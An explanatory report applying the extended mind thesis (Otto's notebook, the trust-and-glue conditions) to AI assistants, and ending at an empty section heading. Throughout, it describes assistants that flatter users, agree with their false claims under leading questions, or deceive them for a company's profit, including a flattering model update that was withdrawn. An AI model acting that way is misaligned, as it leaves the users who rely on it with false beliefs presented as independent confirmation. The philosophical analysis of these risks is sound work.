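# Sycophantic and deceptive AI assistants and the extended mind

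## The extended mind, and assistants that flatter or mislead

According to the extended mind thesis in the philosophy of mind, some of a person's mental states and processes partly consist of things outside the body, such as a notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in *The Extended Mind* (1998), when the most likely candidates were slide rules, pocket calculators and paper organisers. Researchers now ask whether the thesis also applies to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that write replies to what the user types. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a system that engineers train on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. An assistant is about as easy to consult as a notebook, but instead of storing the user's own words it produces new ones each time, which can vary with what the user seems to believe or would like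 to hear.

### Tetris, Otto and the conditions

Clark and Chalmers began with the video game Tetris, in which a player must fit falling shapes into gaps. They compared three ways to judge whether a shape will fit: rotating it in imagination, pressing a button that rotates it on the screen, or (in an imagined future) using a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems as much a part of thinking as the rotation in imagination. But the button sets off the same kind of computation as the implant, only outside the skull, and anyone who treats it differently for that reason assumes the point in dispute.

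Tetris players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to put it in position. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 in imagination. Clark and Chalmers drew from such cases a rule of thumb that Clark later called the Parity Principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does a job that we would call cognitive without hesitation were it done in the head.

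The Tetris cases concern processing, so Clark and Chalmers use a story about two people to extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Her belief about the location was a standing belief, meaning she held it even before she called it to mind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook, which he carries everywhere and consults when he needs it. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook entry does for him what memory does for Inga.

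In *Memento's Revenge*, a later chapter answering critics, Clark says the most common objection breaks Otto's case into two steps. On this view, Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and he acquires a belief about the street when he reads the entry. Clark answers that nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believes her memory holds the address. She simply uses her memory, as Otto, after long practice, uses his notebook.

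Clark and Chalmers then imagined Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street. On their account, the two men hold different beliefs even before they check their notebooks, when nothing in their heads differs. They found the remaining differences between Otto and Inga shallow. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto has to read his entry, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* also sees its memories displayed before it, and they still count as memories.

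Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case that distinguish his notebook from other sources of information. The notebook is a constant in his life, so he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it. He can get at the information easily. He automatically endorses what he finds, accepting it without scrutiny, as people usually accept their own memory. And the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They called the fourth feature arguable, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed them, but they held that the first three certainly play a crucial role. The word "belief" applies less clearly to cases that lack some of these features, and they allowed that some cases may have no definite answer.

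Clark later gave a three-part version that leaves out past endorsement. The resource must be reliably available and typically used; the person must be able to get at the information easily when it matters; and the person must more or less automatically endorse it. Clark described endorsement in the most detail. The person should not usually scrutinize the information as people do one another's opinions, and should trust it about as much as a clear memory. Philosophers call these the trust-and-glue conditions. They are tests for cognitive extension, in which an outside resource counts as part of a person's thinking rather than only an aid to it. Clark judged that Otto's notebook meets the conditions but a book on a shelf at home does not. He also ruled out mobile access to Google because it fails the endorsement condition.

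### Forged entries and other people

Near the end of the 1998 article, Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe newly installed information if someone had tampered with his notebook. They decline to give categorical answers to this and several related questions. The question is hard because a forged entry has all but one of the features they list. Otto can reach it as easily as a genuine entry and would accept it just as readily. It lacks only his past endorsement, the one feature whose importance they doubted.

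In *The Narrow Mind*, a critique of the extended mind thesis, Gertler describes someone replacing Otto's notebook for about an hour with a copy that differs only in the museum's address. She reasons that the copy's contents do not become Otto's beliefs, because he has the copy too briefly for it to be a constant in his life and he never endorsed the altered address. If that is right, it would be much harder to deny that the contents were his beliefs if the copy stayed in place for years.

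Clark returned to tampering in a reply to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who had objected that notebooks and similar tools sit in a shared space where other agents can sabotage them. Clark answered that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind while Otto treats it as reliable and feels no need to double-check it. If Otto came to suspect tampering and grew cautious, the notebook would then stop being a proper part of his mind, whether or not he was right. Clark did not think this left people dangerously exposed, because he took their checking habits to be a fairly good guide to the risk they normally face. That assumption looks safest for old and familiar tools. People have had only a few years to learn when to distrust assistants, compared with centuries for written notes.

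Clark and Chalmers also saw no reason in principle why one person's mind should not extend into another person. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might play the same role for the other as the notebook does for Otto. They wrote that what matters is "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility." A footnote in the online text of *The Extended Mind* gives a real example. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one, would recognise people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. Clark later added that other people meet the conditions only in rare cases.

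An assistant is more like Nell Wooden than like a notebook in that it responds to the person who consults it. The thesis therefore does not rule assistants out just because they respond. The classification could matter outside philosophy. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases be as morally significant as interfering with the person.

### Part of the mind, or only a support for it

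All sides agree that Otto's notebook is scaffolding, meaning outside structure that supports thinking. The rival view is that the notebook is only scaffolding, and that Otto's mind stays in his head even though his thinking depends on the notebook, as much human thinking depends on tools. Shapiro, in a review of work by the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, illustrates this view with a shovel. A digger may need a shovel to dig a hole, but nobody supposes that the digger's muscles extend into it.

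Adams and Aizawa are the best-known defenders of this position. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they granted that thinking could extend beyond the skull but argued that nobody had made the case for any actual instance. Their central objection appears in a later chapter, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, which opens with a joke in which Clark, asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, replies that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. A causal link between two things, however close and dependable, does not make one part of the other. For example, the neurons that drive a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. Likewise, they say, Otto's notebook does not become part of his memory just because he always carries it and implicitly trusts it.

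They argue that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process involving "nonderived content". The content of ink marks is derived, because the marks have meaning only by convention, but brain states, they argue, have meaning without any convention. They also point to regularities that psychologists have found in human memory and perception, and do not expect combinations of brain and tool to show them. They admit that cognitive science has no well-established theory of exactly what makes a process cognitive.

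Clark replies that he never claimed the notebook was cognitive on its own, and that in this respect it is no worse off than a single neuron. The post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), on a blog devoted to the dispute, quotes his complaint that he can hardly understand what it would mean for a neuron or a pencil to be "cognitive" as a brute fact. He bases his case on the role that stored information plays in guiding the whole person's reasoning and behaviour. On the question of content, he imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their heads and read them later. He thinks nobody would deny that these were memories, although the words get their meaning by convention. In the abstract of his direct reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, he attributes much of the dispute to misunderstandings that hide a few real disagreements.

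The coupling objection succeeds against anyone who argues from close connection alone. But Clark also relies on the premise that playing the right role is enough to make a state a belief. The objection does not refute that premise, though it is still open to dispute. Clark favours a coarse notion of the role, in which it is enough that a person typically trusts the information and that it guides choice and reasoning in roughly the usual way. He concedes that he does not know how to argue further with people whose intuitions differ. Gertler, whose intuitions differ sharply, agrees that Otto's notebook and his stored memories have the same status, but concludes that neither is strictly mental. In her view, only what is presently going on in the mind, such as a sensation or a thought, belongs to it without qualification.

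If minds extend at all, can they extend into an assistant that flatters or misleads? We can study this question without settling whether minds do extend. Someone who sides with Adams and Aizawa will deny that they do, but still has reason to care about the answer, since a person can rely on a bad aid as heavily as on a good one. Clark is well disposed to the general idea, and in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) he describes building hybrid thinking systems, which fluidly take in non-biological resources, as part of basic human nature. The question here is about the user's mind. Whether a language model has an extended mind of its own is a different question, though it sometimes goes under a similar name. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a model to a searchable store of Clark's writings and concluded that the store had not become an extension of the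 model.

### Sycophancy, deception and framing sensitivity

Suppose Otto gives up his notebook and asks an assistant for the museum's address. The assistant could give him a wrong answer in several ways, and the error depends on something different in each.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts warrant. For example, the assistant correctly answers "53rd Street", Otto objects that he is sure it was 51st, and the assistant apologises and compliments him on his memory. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because users are often right, and an assistant ought to change its answer when a user supplies good evidence. The difference is not always obvious, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises this problem in its title. Research on users often describes the behaviour as stance adaptation, in which an assistant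 adjusts its position to match the user's. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) starts by treating the effect on trust as an open question, since users who notice that the new stance conflicts with the facts, or with an earlier reply, may see it as manipulation and trust the assistant less.

Deception means systematically causing false beliefs in a user to serve some goal other than truth. If a company earned money from visitors to a shop on 51st Street, and built an assistant that sent museum-goers there, the assistant's answers would be deceptive, and the intention would clearly be the company's. People disagree about whether deception can occur without intention, for instance when training has rewarded a model for replies that happen to mislead. If it can, some sycophancy is also deception, because it regularly leaves users with false beliefs for the sake of their approval.

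Framing sensitivity is a change in the answer caused by how the user words the question, or by what the user seems to believe, when the facts stay the same. If Otto asks "Where is the museum?", the assistant answers 53rd Street, but if he asks "The museum is on 51st, isn't it?", it says yes. Researchers can test for this with matched prompts. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) includes pairs that describe the same level of expertise either in the first person, as a user who has just started high-school statistics, or in the third person, as a novice who has. Only the framing differs within each pair, so it accounts for any difference in the answers. Framing sensitivity overlaps with sycophancy when the answer shifts toward the user's opinion, but it can also occur without flattering anyone. An assistant that praised every poem it received would be sycophantic without being sensitive to framing.

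Plain error is different from all of these. An assistant makes a plain error if it gives 51st Street to everyone, regardless of how they ask or who profits, because its training text contained a mistake. The extended mind thesis easily accommodates such errors. Twin Otto's notebook contains one, and Clark and Chalmers count it as his false belief, much as Inga would hold a false belief if she misremembered the street. A mistake that stays the same also has a fair chance of being discovered, since Twin Otto will walk to 51st Street and find no museum, and he can then correct the entry permanently.

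Where the other kinds of error occur depends on the user's beliefs, other people's interests, or the wording of the question. A sycophantic assistant tends to be wrong where its user is already wrong, so consulting it adds confidence without an independent check. A deceptive assistant is wrong where someone else benefits from the error. A framing-sensitive assistant may give a different answer when the user rewords the question, and a user who always asks in the same leading way may never find this out.

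Assistants that flatter, deceive or follow the wording of the question seem to need checking, which is the usual advice for such sources. But the trust-and-glue conditions for making an assistant part of a mind require trust without scrutiny. They concern how a person treats a resource, not whether it deserves that treatment, and Gertler points out that even a deceiving demon in control of someone's thoughts could satisfy them. A user who accepts an assistant's replies as Otto accepts his notebook comes closest to meeting the conditions but has the least protection against flattery and deceit. Checking provides that protection, but on Clark's own account a notebook that Otto feels he must double-check is no longer part of his mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that a person who uses a language model well consults it rather than extending into it. *Doom Researching*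 (2026) reports that Clark now recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical practices for deciding which outside help to let in. Philosophers also disagree about whether a tool that nobody checks can give its user knowledge.

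## Whether an assistant meets the original conditions

Suppose Otto has used an assistant instead of his notebook for a year. He carries it on his phone, asks it for addresses and appointments, and acts on its answers. The assistant raises a different difficulty for each of the four features Clark and Chalmers found in the notebook: constancy, easy access, automatic endorsement and past endorsement.

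### Constancy and access

Clark and Chalmers described constancy mainly in terms of Otto's habit of checking his notebook before he acts or answers "I don't know". They expected the internet to fail several of their conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That description fits many more people now than it did in 1998. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31 per cent of adults reported interacting with AI several times a day, although some of those interactions may not be conversations with an assistant.

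The entries in Otto's notebook also stay the same until he changes them, a feature Clark and Chalmers had no reason to list. A company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight and keep the assistant's name. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew because the model had become too flattering. An update can also improve an assistant. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024) report that one of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. It gave a date in the early nineteenth century, nearly 300 years after his death. In July it answered the same question with 1502, which is about right. The researchers suggest that feedback from users may have corrected the error, but with so few answers to compare, the difference could also be due to chance.

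An overnight change does not clearly disqualify the assistant, since Inga's memory changes overnight too. Clark and Chalmers also allowed that constancy might depend only on present dispositions, not on history. On that reading, Otto's reliance survives the update because he consults the assistant as much as before. But his beliefs may change. If the new model gives a different address for the museum, Otto's belief about its location changed while he was asleep, without his learning or forgetting anything. This is consistent with the extended mind thesis, which already implies that Otto and Twin Otto differ in belief because their notebooks differ. If so, a company could change the beliefs of a great many users at once by releasing a new model.

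Access looks like the easiest condition for an assistant to meet. Otto can question an assistant faster than he can leaf through a notebook, and Clark and Chalmers did not require a fast connection. They imagined Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain, and said she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can get at the information. They would hesitate only if she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results.

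However, Clark's condition requires easy access to information "contained in the resource", and it is unclear what an assistant contains. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a language model produces a reply. The system breaks the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers of calculation to get a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation to choose the next. So Otto has easy access to an answer, but the sentence giving the museum's address need not exist anywhere until he asks for it. The model also works from everything Otto has typed in the conversation, including his guesses.

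### Trust that comes with fluency

Clark ruled out search engines because users don't automatically endorse what they find. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the user has to choose among them. An assistant returns one reply in ordinary prose, and Heersmink and colleagues argue that this makes people less inclined to question it.

Heersmink and colleagues describe two tendencies that they think can produce unwarranted trust in an assistant. Users tend to treat the assistant as something like a person, because it calls itself "I", takes follow-up questions, and pauses before replying as a person would while thinking. With practice, users also stop noticing the interface, much as an experienced carpenter attends to the nail and not the hammer. The replies are easy to read, so the exchange flows and people can lose track of time. The case is mostly philosophical, with some support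 from earlier research linking trust in chatbots to how human they seem. Heersmink and colleagues stress that users differ a great deal. They also note that most of the answers are correct, which gives people some reason for trust but leaves them less prepared for the wrong ones.

The flow breaks when a user notices a mistake, but noticing one requires some knowledge of the subject. A user who knows that Leonardo was a Renaissance painter will stop at a nineteenth-century date for the Mona Lisa, but users who don't know this will read on, and they are also more likely to have needed to ask.

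Clark counts the same ease of use in favour of the notebook, which he calls transparent equipment because Otto uses it without thinking about it. The two views don't conflict, because Clark asks whether the notebook works in Otto's life as memory works in Inga's, while Heersmink and colleagues ask whether a user's trust matches how trustworthy the system is. An assistant could pass Clark's test because of the same qualities that make its users trust it too much.

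Whether an assistant meets the endorsement condition depends on who is using it. The same program could be part of a credulous user's mind but only a reference work for a careful user. It could also depend on the subject. Clark and Chalmers thought that trust and reliance between people might be strong enough only in specific areas, as when a waiter keeps track of a regular customer's favourite meals. Similarly, a person might accept an assistant's spelling without thinking but check everything it says about medicine.

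### The user's own view, returned

Users have not previously endorsed most of what an assistant tells them. Clark and Chalmers doubted that past endorsement is necessary, but if it is, nearly all of an assistant's output fails to meet their conditions.

Past endorsement does explain, though, why people trust their own notes so readily. Richard Heersmink (2015), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, says we implicitly trust such notes because we endorsed the information, recorded it ourselves, and believe nobody has tampered with it. He describes an Australian television commercial in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home uses a computer to add things he wants to the same list. On a paper list, the parent could have recognized the child's handwriting. Once a tool is connected to a network, finding an item on my list is no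 longer good evidence that I put it there.

Sycophancy causes a different confusion about where information came from. If Otto suggests 51st Street and a sycophantic assistant agrees, the content of the reply is his own. He endorsed it a few seconds earlier, and the assistant produced it because he did, so in a sense the reply meets the fourth condition better than any ordinary answer could. But it reaches him as confirmation from something that seems to know about museums, so it looks like a second reason to believe the address when it only repeats the first. When Otto reads his own handwriting, he knows who wrote it, and rereading the entry does not give him another reason to believe it.

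This suggests that Clark and Chalmers gave up something useful when they treated past endorsement as optional. They were probably right that a belief need not begin with endorsement, since people pick up many beliefs without noticing. A weaker requirement would be that a person can usually tell which of the stored information they contributed. Otto's notebook easily meets this requirement because every entry is his. A sycophantic assistant fails it because it repeats some of a user's opinions in the same way that it presents facts the user never supplied.

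### One museum, two answers

One morning Otto asks the assistant, "Where is the museum?", and it answers 53rd Street. That afternoon, half remembering something he overheard, he asks in a new conversation, "It's on 51st Street, isn't it?" The assistant agrees. A current assistant would probably get such a famous address right both times, so the museum stands for any question on which a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

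At noon, when he was not asking anything, Otto seems to have had no belief about which street the museum was on. If he believed it was on 53rd Street, it is strange that consulting the place where the belief was stored would send him to 51st, and if he believed it was on 51st, the morning's answer is just as strange. He could hardly have believed both, since nothing in his behaviour suggests contradictory opinions about the building. The remaining possibility is that he had only a tendency to form a belief when he asked, with the wording of the question helping to decide which. Such a tendency is not a standing belief, just as a person sitting opposite a clock is disposed to form a belief about the time but does not have it before looking up.

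By contrast, if Otto opens his notebook expecting to read 51st Street, the entry still reads 53rd, and he finds out that he was wrong. It made sense to say that he already had the belief because the entry was there before he looked and is the same however he consults it.

A defender of the assistant could object that the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, are the same in the morning and in the afternoon. Perhaps they encode the right address both times, and the leading question only keeps the model from giving it. That may be a good reason to say that the model has the information, but it is a much weaker reason to say that Otto believes it. On Clark's account, information counts as a person's belief because of the part it plays in guiding what that person does. The address in the parameters guides Otto only when the assistant gives it to him, which it does not do that afternoon.

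The argument applies only where the answer depends on the wording, and for many questions it does not. If an assistant gives the same reply to every phrasing Otto would ordinarily use, that reply serves him as well as a stored one, even though the system generates it each time. Such an answer could still count as a standing belief if the other conditions hold. In between are answers that stay the same when the user mildly suggests a different one but change when the suggestion is firm. These look like the intermediate cases that Clark and Chalmers left without a definite answer.

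### The reply from suggestible memory

The best reply to this argument is that it also applies to human memory. People reconstruct memories when they need them, rather than looking them up as in a notebook, and the way someone questions them affects the result. If an assistant cannot hold Otto's beliefs because its answers depend on how a question is worded, Inga's brain may not hold hers either.

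The classic evidence comes from Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer's *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). In their first experiment, 45 students watched the same seven short films of traffic accidents and answered questions about each. The important question was how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and Loftus and Palmer used a different verb for each of five groups of nine students. The average estimates were 40.5 miles per hour for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

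The verb might have changed the students' guesses about speed without changing what they remembered. Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to test whether the memory itself changed. This time 150 students watched one film of a crash. Fifty answered the speed question worded with "smashed", fifty answered it worded with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked all of them whether they had seen any broken glass, though there was none in the film. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said they had, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group not asked about speed.

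These results are a problem for anyone who thinks a standing belief must be stored unchanged, but they fit the argument about Otto better than they first seem to. The students were poor judges of speed. Four of the films showed staged collisions at known speeds, and the students' average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20 and 36.1 for one at 40. A student who answered "34" probably had only a vague impression and worked out a number when asked, so it would be odd to say the student already believed the cars were going 34. We already decline to credit people with a standing belief when their answer depends on the verb in the question. Inga's knowledge of a familiar address is much firmer, and a single leading question would probably not change it.

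If so, the important distinction is between stable and unstable information, and both kinds exist inside and outside the head. Parity then requires judging memories and an assistant's answers by the same standard. An answer can count as part of the user's mind if it would stay the same when the question was reworded, and a memory that would change should not count.

The first remaining difference is how long the effect lasts. In the second experiment a single word still affected answers a week later, so the students who "remembered" glass had acquired a new memory, and arguably a new false belief. Otto's assistant agreed with him without storing his answer, so it may go back to 53rd Street as soon as he starts a new conversation and asks neutrally. This difference narrows if the assistant keeps notes about its user between conversations, since it might then record his mistake and repeat it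 later, which would make it more like a suggestible witness.

Another difference is in how people regulate their own memories. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, accepts that a state's causal role decides whether it is cognitive, but argues that Otto's notebook does not play the role of memory because it neither reconstructs the past nor regulates what he comes to accept. An assistant does reconstruct, so it answers that part of the objection better than the notebook does. It is far less clear that an assistant regulates what Otto accepts. People often notice when a memory is dim and hold back from relying on it. An assistant that gives in to a leading question can answer as fluently as when it is right, so Otto has no cue to doubt it.

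It also matters that the assistant's errors lean toward what Otto already believes, because he takes them as agreement from someone else. Memory is also biased, often in its owner's favor, but when Inga wrongly convinces herself that the museum is on 51st Street, she does not think anyone else has agreed with her.

### Assistants with a store of their own

Many assistants now look things up before they reply, which might supply the stored entry that the argument found missing. The experiment by Smart and colleagues with Clark's writings shows how far it does. They cut 58 of his publications into short passages and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, an application converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and sends them with the question to the language model, which writes the reply.

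They tried splitting the texts by paragraph and by section. When asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the paragraph version found a passage that mentioned her and answered correctly. The section version found nothing relevant and failed to identify that Clark had a cat. Both versions contained the same sentence about Lolo from Clark's book, but the search missed it in the longer passages because so much other text surrounded it. The same stored texts can therefore produce different answers, depending on what the search finds and how the model uses it. Because the search starts from the user's question, rewording the question can also change what it finds.

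Smart and colleagues denied that the store extended the model, mainly because the application started each search and the model only received the results. According to a footnote, this is the lead author's view, and the three authors do not all agree on how much the point matters. The obstacle does not arise for Otto, because he asks the questions himself. Smart and colleagues imagine him replacing his notebook with a portable device connected to a database of this kind. The comparison works well if the device shows him his own entries word for word, since the model would then be little more than a quick way of finding the page. The more the model rewrites the entries to suit his question, the less he can be said to have believed the result beforehand.

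Smart and colleagues also consider an Inga who keeps a notebook although she remembers the address. They see no reason to deny that the notebook plays a cognitive role if she looks up the address and acts on what she reads, but it plays no such role if she then goes by her memory anyway. The same holds for a model that receives Otto's notes and can either use them or fall back on what it learned in training. If the model doesn't use the notes, its reply cannot express a belief stored in them.

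### Proposals to change the conditions

Some philosophers think the problems with assistants are a reason to revise the conditions. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes adding a condition called maintainability. It requires a person to keep evaluating whether an outside component is available, accessible and trustworthy, and to remove it from the extended system when it fails. A notebook that meets the conditions today will most likely meet them next year, but an AI system is active and can change, and it may come to influence what its user wants. Oliveira cites research on music recommendations that shifted listeners' preferences, although nobody had designed the system to do that. Oliveira also demands that AI systems remain subordinate to people and have an off switch, and advises against forming extended systems with AI until we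 understand it better.

Constant evaluation is hard to reconcile with a condition that requires the user not to scrutinise answers. Otto could still meet the condition if he checked the assistant as a whole from time to time and trusted individual answers in between. But a sycophantic assistant may pass if he tests it only on facts he has no opinion about, because sycophancy appears only when the user has already taken a side. He would also need to make some false statements and see whether the assistant corrects him.

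*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) instead drops the requirement that users endorse a tool's output automatically. It adopts the term "AI extenders" from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019) for tools that need not meet this requirement. Unlike a notebook or a calculator, an extender is adaptive and capable. Its users may lose their own abilities, become dependent on it, or be manipulated through it. The paper prefers this idea because of evidence that models judge their own accuracy poorly. In one 2024 study it cites, models mostly gave confidence ratings between 80 and 100 per cent whether or not they were right. People who know this will not accept replies automatically, so their use of a model does not meet the classical conditions. The paper therefore argues that they consult the model rather than extend their minds into it.

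That conclusion is convincing for people who use a model well. It doesn't settle the case of people who use it badly, and under the classical conditions the model may count as part of their minds precisely because they do not check its output. Another problem is that, without the endorsement condition, the category will include search engines and perhaps most reference works. *Faster AI* gives this problem little weight because it treats the classification as less important than the practical questions of what the person and the system can achieve together and what happens to the person's abilities without the system.

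Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think the original trust-and-glue conditions were made for the wrong kind of object, because they assume that only the person generates anything and that the tool stays passive. With a passive tool, the less a user notices it, the more fully it follows the user's intentions. Their counterexample is a smart racket that anticipates and adjusts a player's strokes. The player feels only uninterrupted play, so smooth use doesn't show who is in control.

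"Midtended" is a proposed term for something between what a person intends and what extends the person. Midtention occurs when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of how someone intentionally makes a product, and that person keeps some sense of being its author. In one example, a speaker wants to describe a philosopher's writing but cannot find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it as exactly what he meant. Software that completes sentences could do the same while a person writes.

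Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify asking ChatGPT a question as conversation, because each side produces complete utterances, whereas midtention works at the finer scale of words and movements within a single act of making. Otto's question about the museum is therefore not a case of midtention, and their account concerns how people produce texts and pictures more than what they believe beforehand. The account does help with sycophancy in software that completes people's writing. They say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is close to what they were about to write, or out of trust or laziness. A system that is good at predicting a writer's next words will also predict the writer's mistakes. If Otto began a message to a friend about meeting at the museum, and the software filled in 51st Street because he had written it before, the software would repeat his error and he would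 feel that he had written it himself.

### Integration in degrees

These arguments all treat extension as all-or-nothing. A later group of theorists prefers to ask how closely a person and a tool work together. They also put less weight on parity, since a useful tool often does what the brain does badly. John Sutton's *Distributed cognition* (2006) sets out several dimensions for analysing such systems. Kim Sterelny, in work that Heersmink summarises, looked at how much people trust a resource, whether they share it, and how far they have fitted it to themselves. Most of the books in Sterelny's professional library are interchangeable with other copies, but he has individualised some with underlining and comments. A few resources, such as Otto's notebook, become entrenched, which means that the person's habits have adapted to the resource as much as the resource has adapted to the person.

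Heersmink combined these proposals into eight dimensions. Each describes the relation between a person and a tool, so the same tool can score differently with different people. Heersmink says higher scores mean a more tightly coupled system, but he does not offer the dimensions as necessary and sufficient conditions for an extended mind. He rates Otto's notebook on most of them. He wrote before chat assistants existed, so the scores below are this report's application of his scheme. They assume a practised user who consults the assistant every day.

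| Dimension | Otto's notebook | An assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Medium: he writes an entry and later reads it back unchanged | High: each reply affects his next question, and the question affects the next reply |
| Reliability of access | High: he only has to carry it | Medium to high: it needs power, usually a connection, and a company that keeps it running |
| Durability | High: a permanent relationship | Medium: he may use it for years, but the model changes |
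| Trust | High: he wrote the entries and accepts them without thinking | Varies: high for users who stop checking, low for wary ones |
| Procedural transparency (using it without attention) | High after practice | High after practice |
| Informational transparency (ease of understanding) | High: his own words | High: plain language, simpler on request |
| Individualisation | High: entrenched | Low at first, higher if it stores his history and adapts to him |
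| Transformation (how use changes person and tool) | Medium: it has reshaped his routines, but changes only when he writes in it | High: his habits change, and so do its replies |

The notebook does better where a long shared history matters. The assistant's advantage is that it and the user keep responding to each other, which Heersmink regards as a considerably tighter form of integration than storing and retrieving notes. He declines to rank the dimensions, so there is no total score. He reports that Robert Clowes, one of the philosophers who later worked with Clark on the language model experiment, thought transparency and trust were the most important dimensions for external memory. On that weighting, an assistant whose user trusts it comes close to the notebook.

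None of the eight dimensions measures accuracy. Heersmink defines trust as the user's attitude to whether information is true, so trust may be high when the information is false. Sycophancy could therefore raise an assistant's scores without making it more useful, because agreeable replies are easy to accept, closely fitted to one person, and may well bring that person back. The dimensions also don't measure whether the tool would have given the same answer to a differently worded question. On the day Otto's assistant told him both that the museum was on 53rd Street and that it was on 51st, the pair could have scored high on nearly every row of the table, even though Otto had no standing belief about where the museum was.

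## Whether a tool used without checking can give knowledge

Suppose Otto's assistant had none of these faults. It answers "53rd Street" however he words the question, and he acts on the answer without checking it. His belief is stable and true, but most philosophers think knowledge requires more than true belief, since a lucky guess can also be true. They disagree about what else it requires, and so about whether Otto can know the address through a tool he never checks. Some of their accounts also work better than others when the assistant flatters him.

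### Why being right is not enough

According to process reliabilism, a simple theory of knowledge, people know something when their belief is true and comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. They don't have to be aware that the process is reliable. The theory suits the extended mind well, since consulting a notebook can be a reliable process whether or not Otto ever thinks about its reliability.

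The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that always being right is not enough for knowledge, using a case that Clark (2015) retells in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*. A man called Temp forms his beliefs about the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is faulty, but a hidden helper keeps the room at whatever temperature it shows, so Temp is always right. Pritchard says that Temp still doesn't know the temperature, because his success comes from the helper and not from any ability of his own.

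Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, attributes the lack of knowledge in cases like this to the "direction of fit". When people know something, their belief is true because it corresponds to the facts, whereas here the helper changes the facts to suit the belief. Clark adds the practical worry that if the helper fell ill, Temp would start making mistakes, and nobody who relied on Temp would have had any reason to expect them. He compares Temp to a darts player who hits the bull's-eye every time with a self-steering dart. We would stop admiring the player's aim once we found out.

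Pritchard concludes that knowledge requires an ability of the knower as well as a reliable process. In the stronger version of his condition, the person's cognitive agency must deserve most of the credit for the true belief, while the weaker version requires only a significant share. Both versions require the process to be integrated into the person's "cognitive character", roughly their stable set of abilities and habits for forming beliefs.

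Pritchard prefers the weaker version because it allows people to gain knowledge from strangers. In one example, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town and asks the first person she meets for directions. She is lucky to have met someone reliable, but her own judgment also contributes, since she would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed something plainly false.

### Clark's dilemma

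Pritchard thought his weaker condition fitted the extended mind closely. In his version of the story, Otto notices that his memory is failing, decides to keep a notebook, and takes care to keep it with him, so he deserves some credit for what he learns from it. Clark replies that he and Chalmers left all this out on purpose, because people don't normally experience their own memory as something they have decided to use. The more Otto thinks about the notebook and whether it is reliable, the less it resembles memory.

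Clark builds a dilemma from this. If Otto consciously treats the notebook's reliability as something he must look after, the notebook looks at that moment like outside equipment. He may learn the address from it, but it is not part of him. If he does not treat it this way, the notebook can be part of him, but his true belief no longer seems to depend on any ability of his, which puts him in the same position as Temp. So it appears that the same notebook cannot both extend Otto's mind and let him know where the museum is. Clark thinks this threatens the extended mind thesis itself, because it would be odd if an object could hold a person's beliefs but could never give that person knowledge.

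Anyone who just wants correct answers can check the tool without losing anything, since careful use of outside equipment is a good way to find things out. The dilemma is a problem only for those who also want the tool to be part of the mind. They might question whether the two demands should go together. Naeem (2020), in *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, points out that not every cognitive process aims at knowledge, and asks why the same conditions should explain both how a tool becomes part of someone's thinking and how it gives them knowledge.

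### Monitoring in the background

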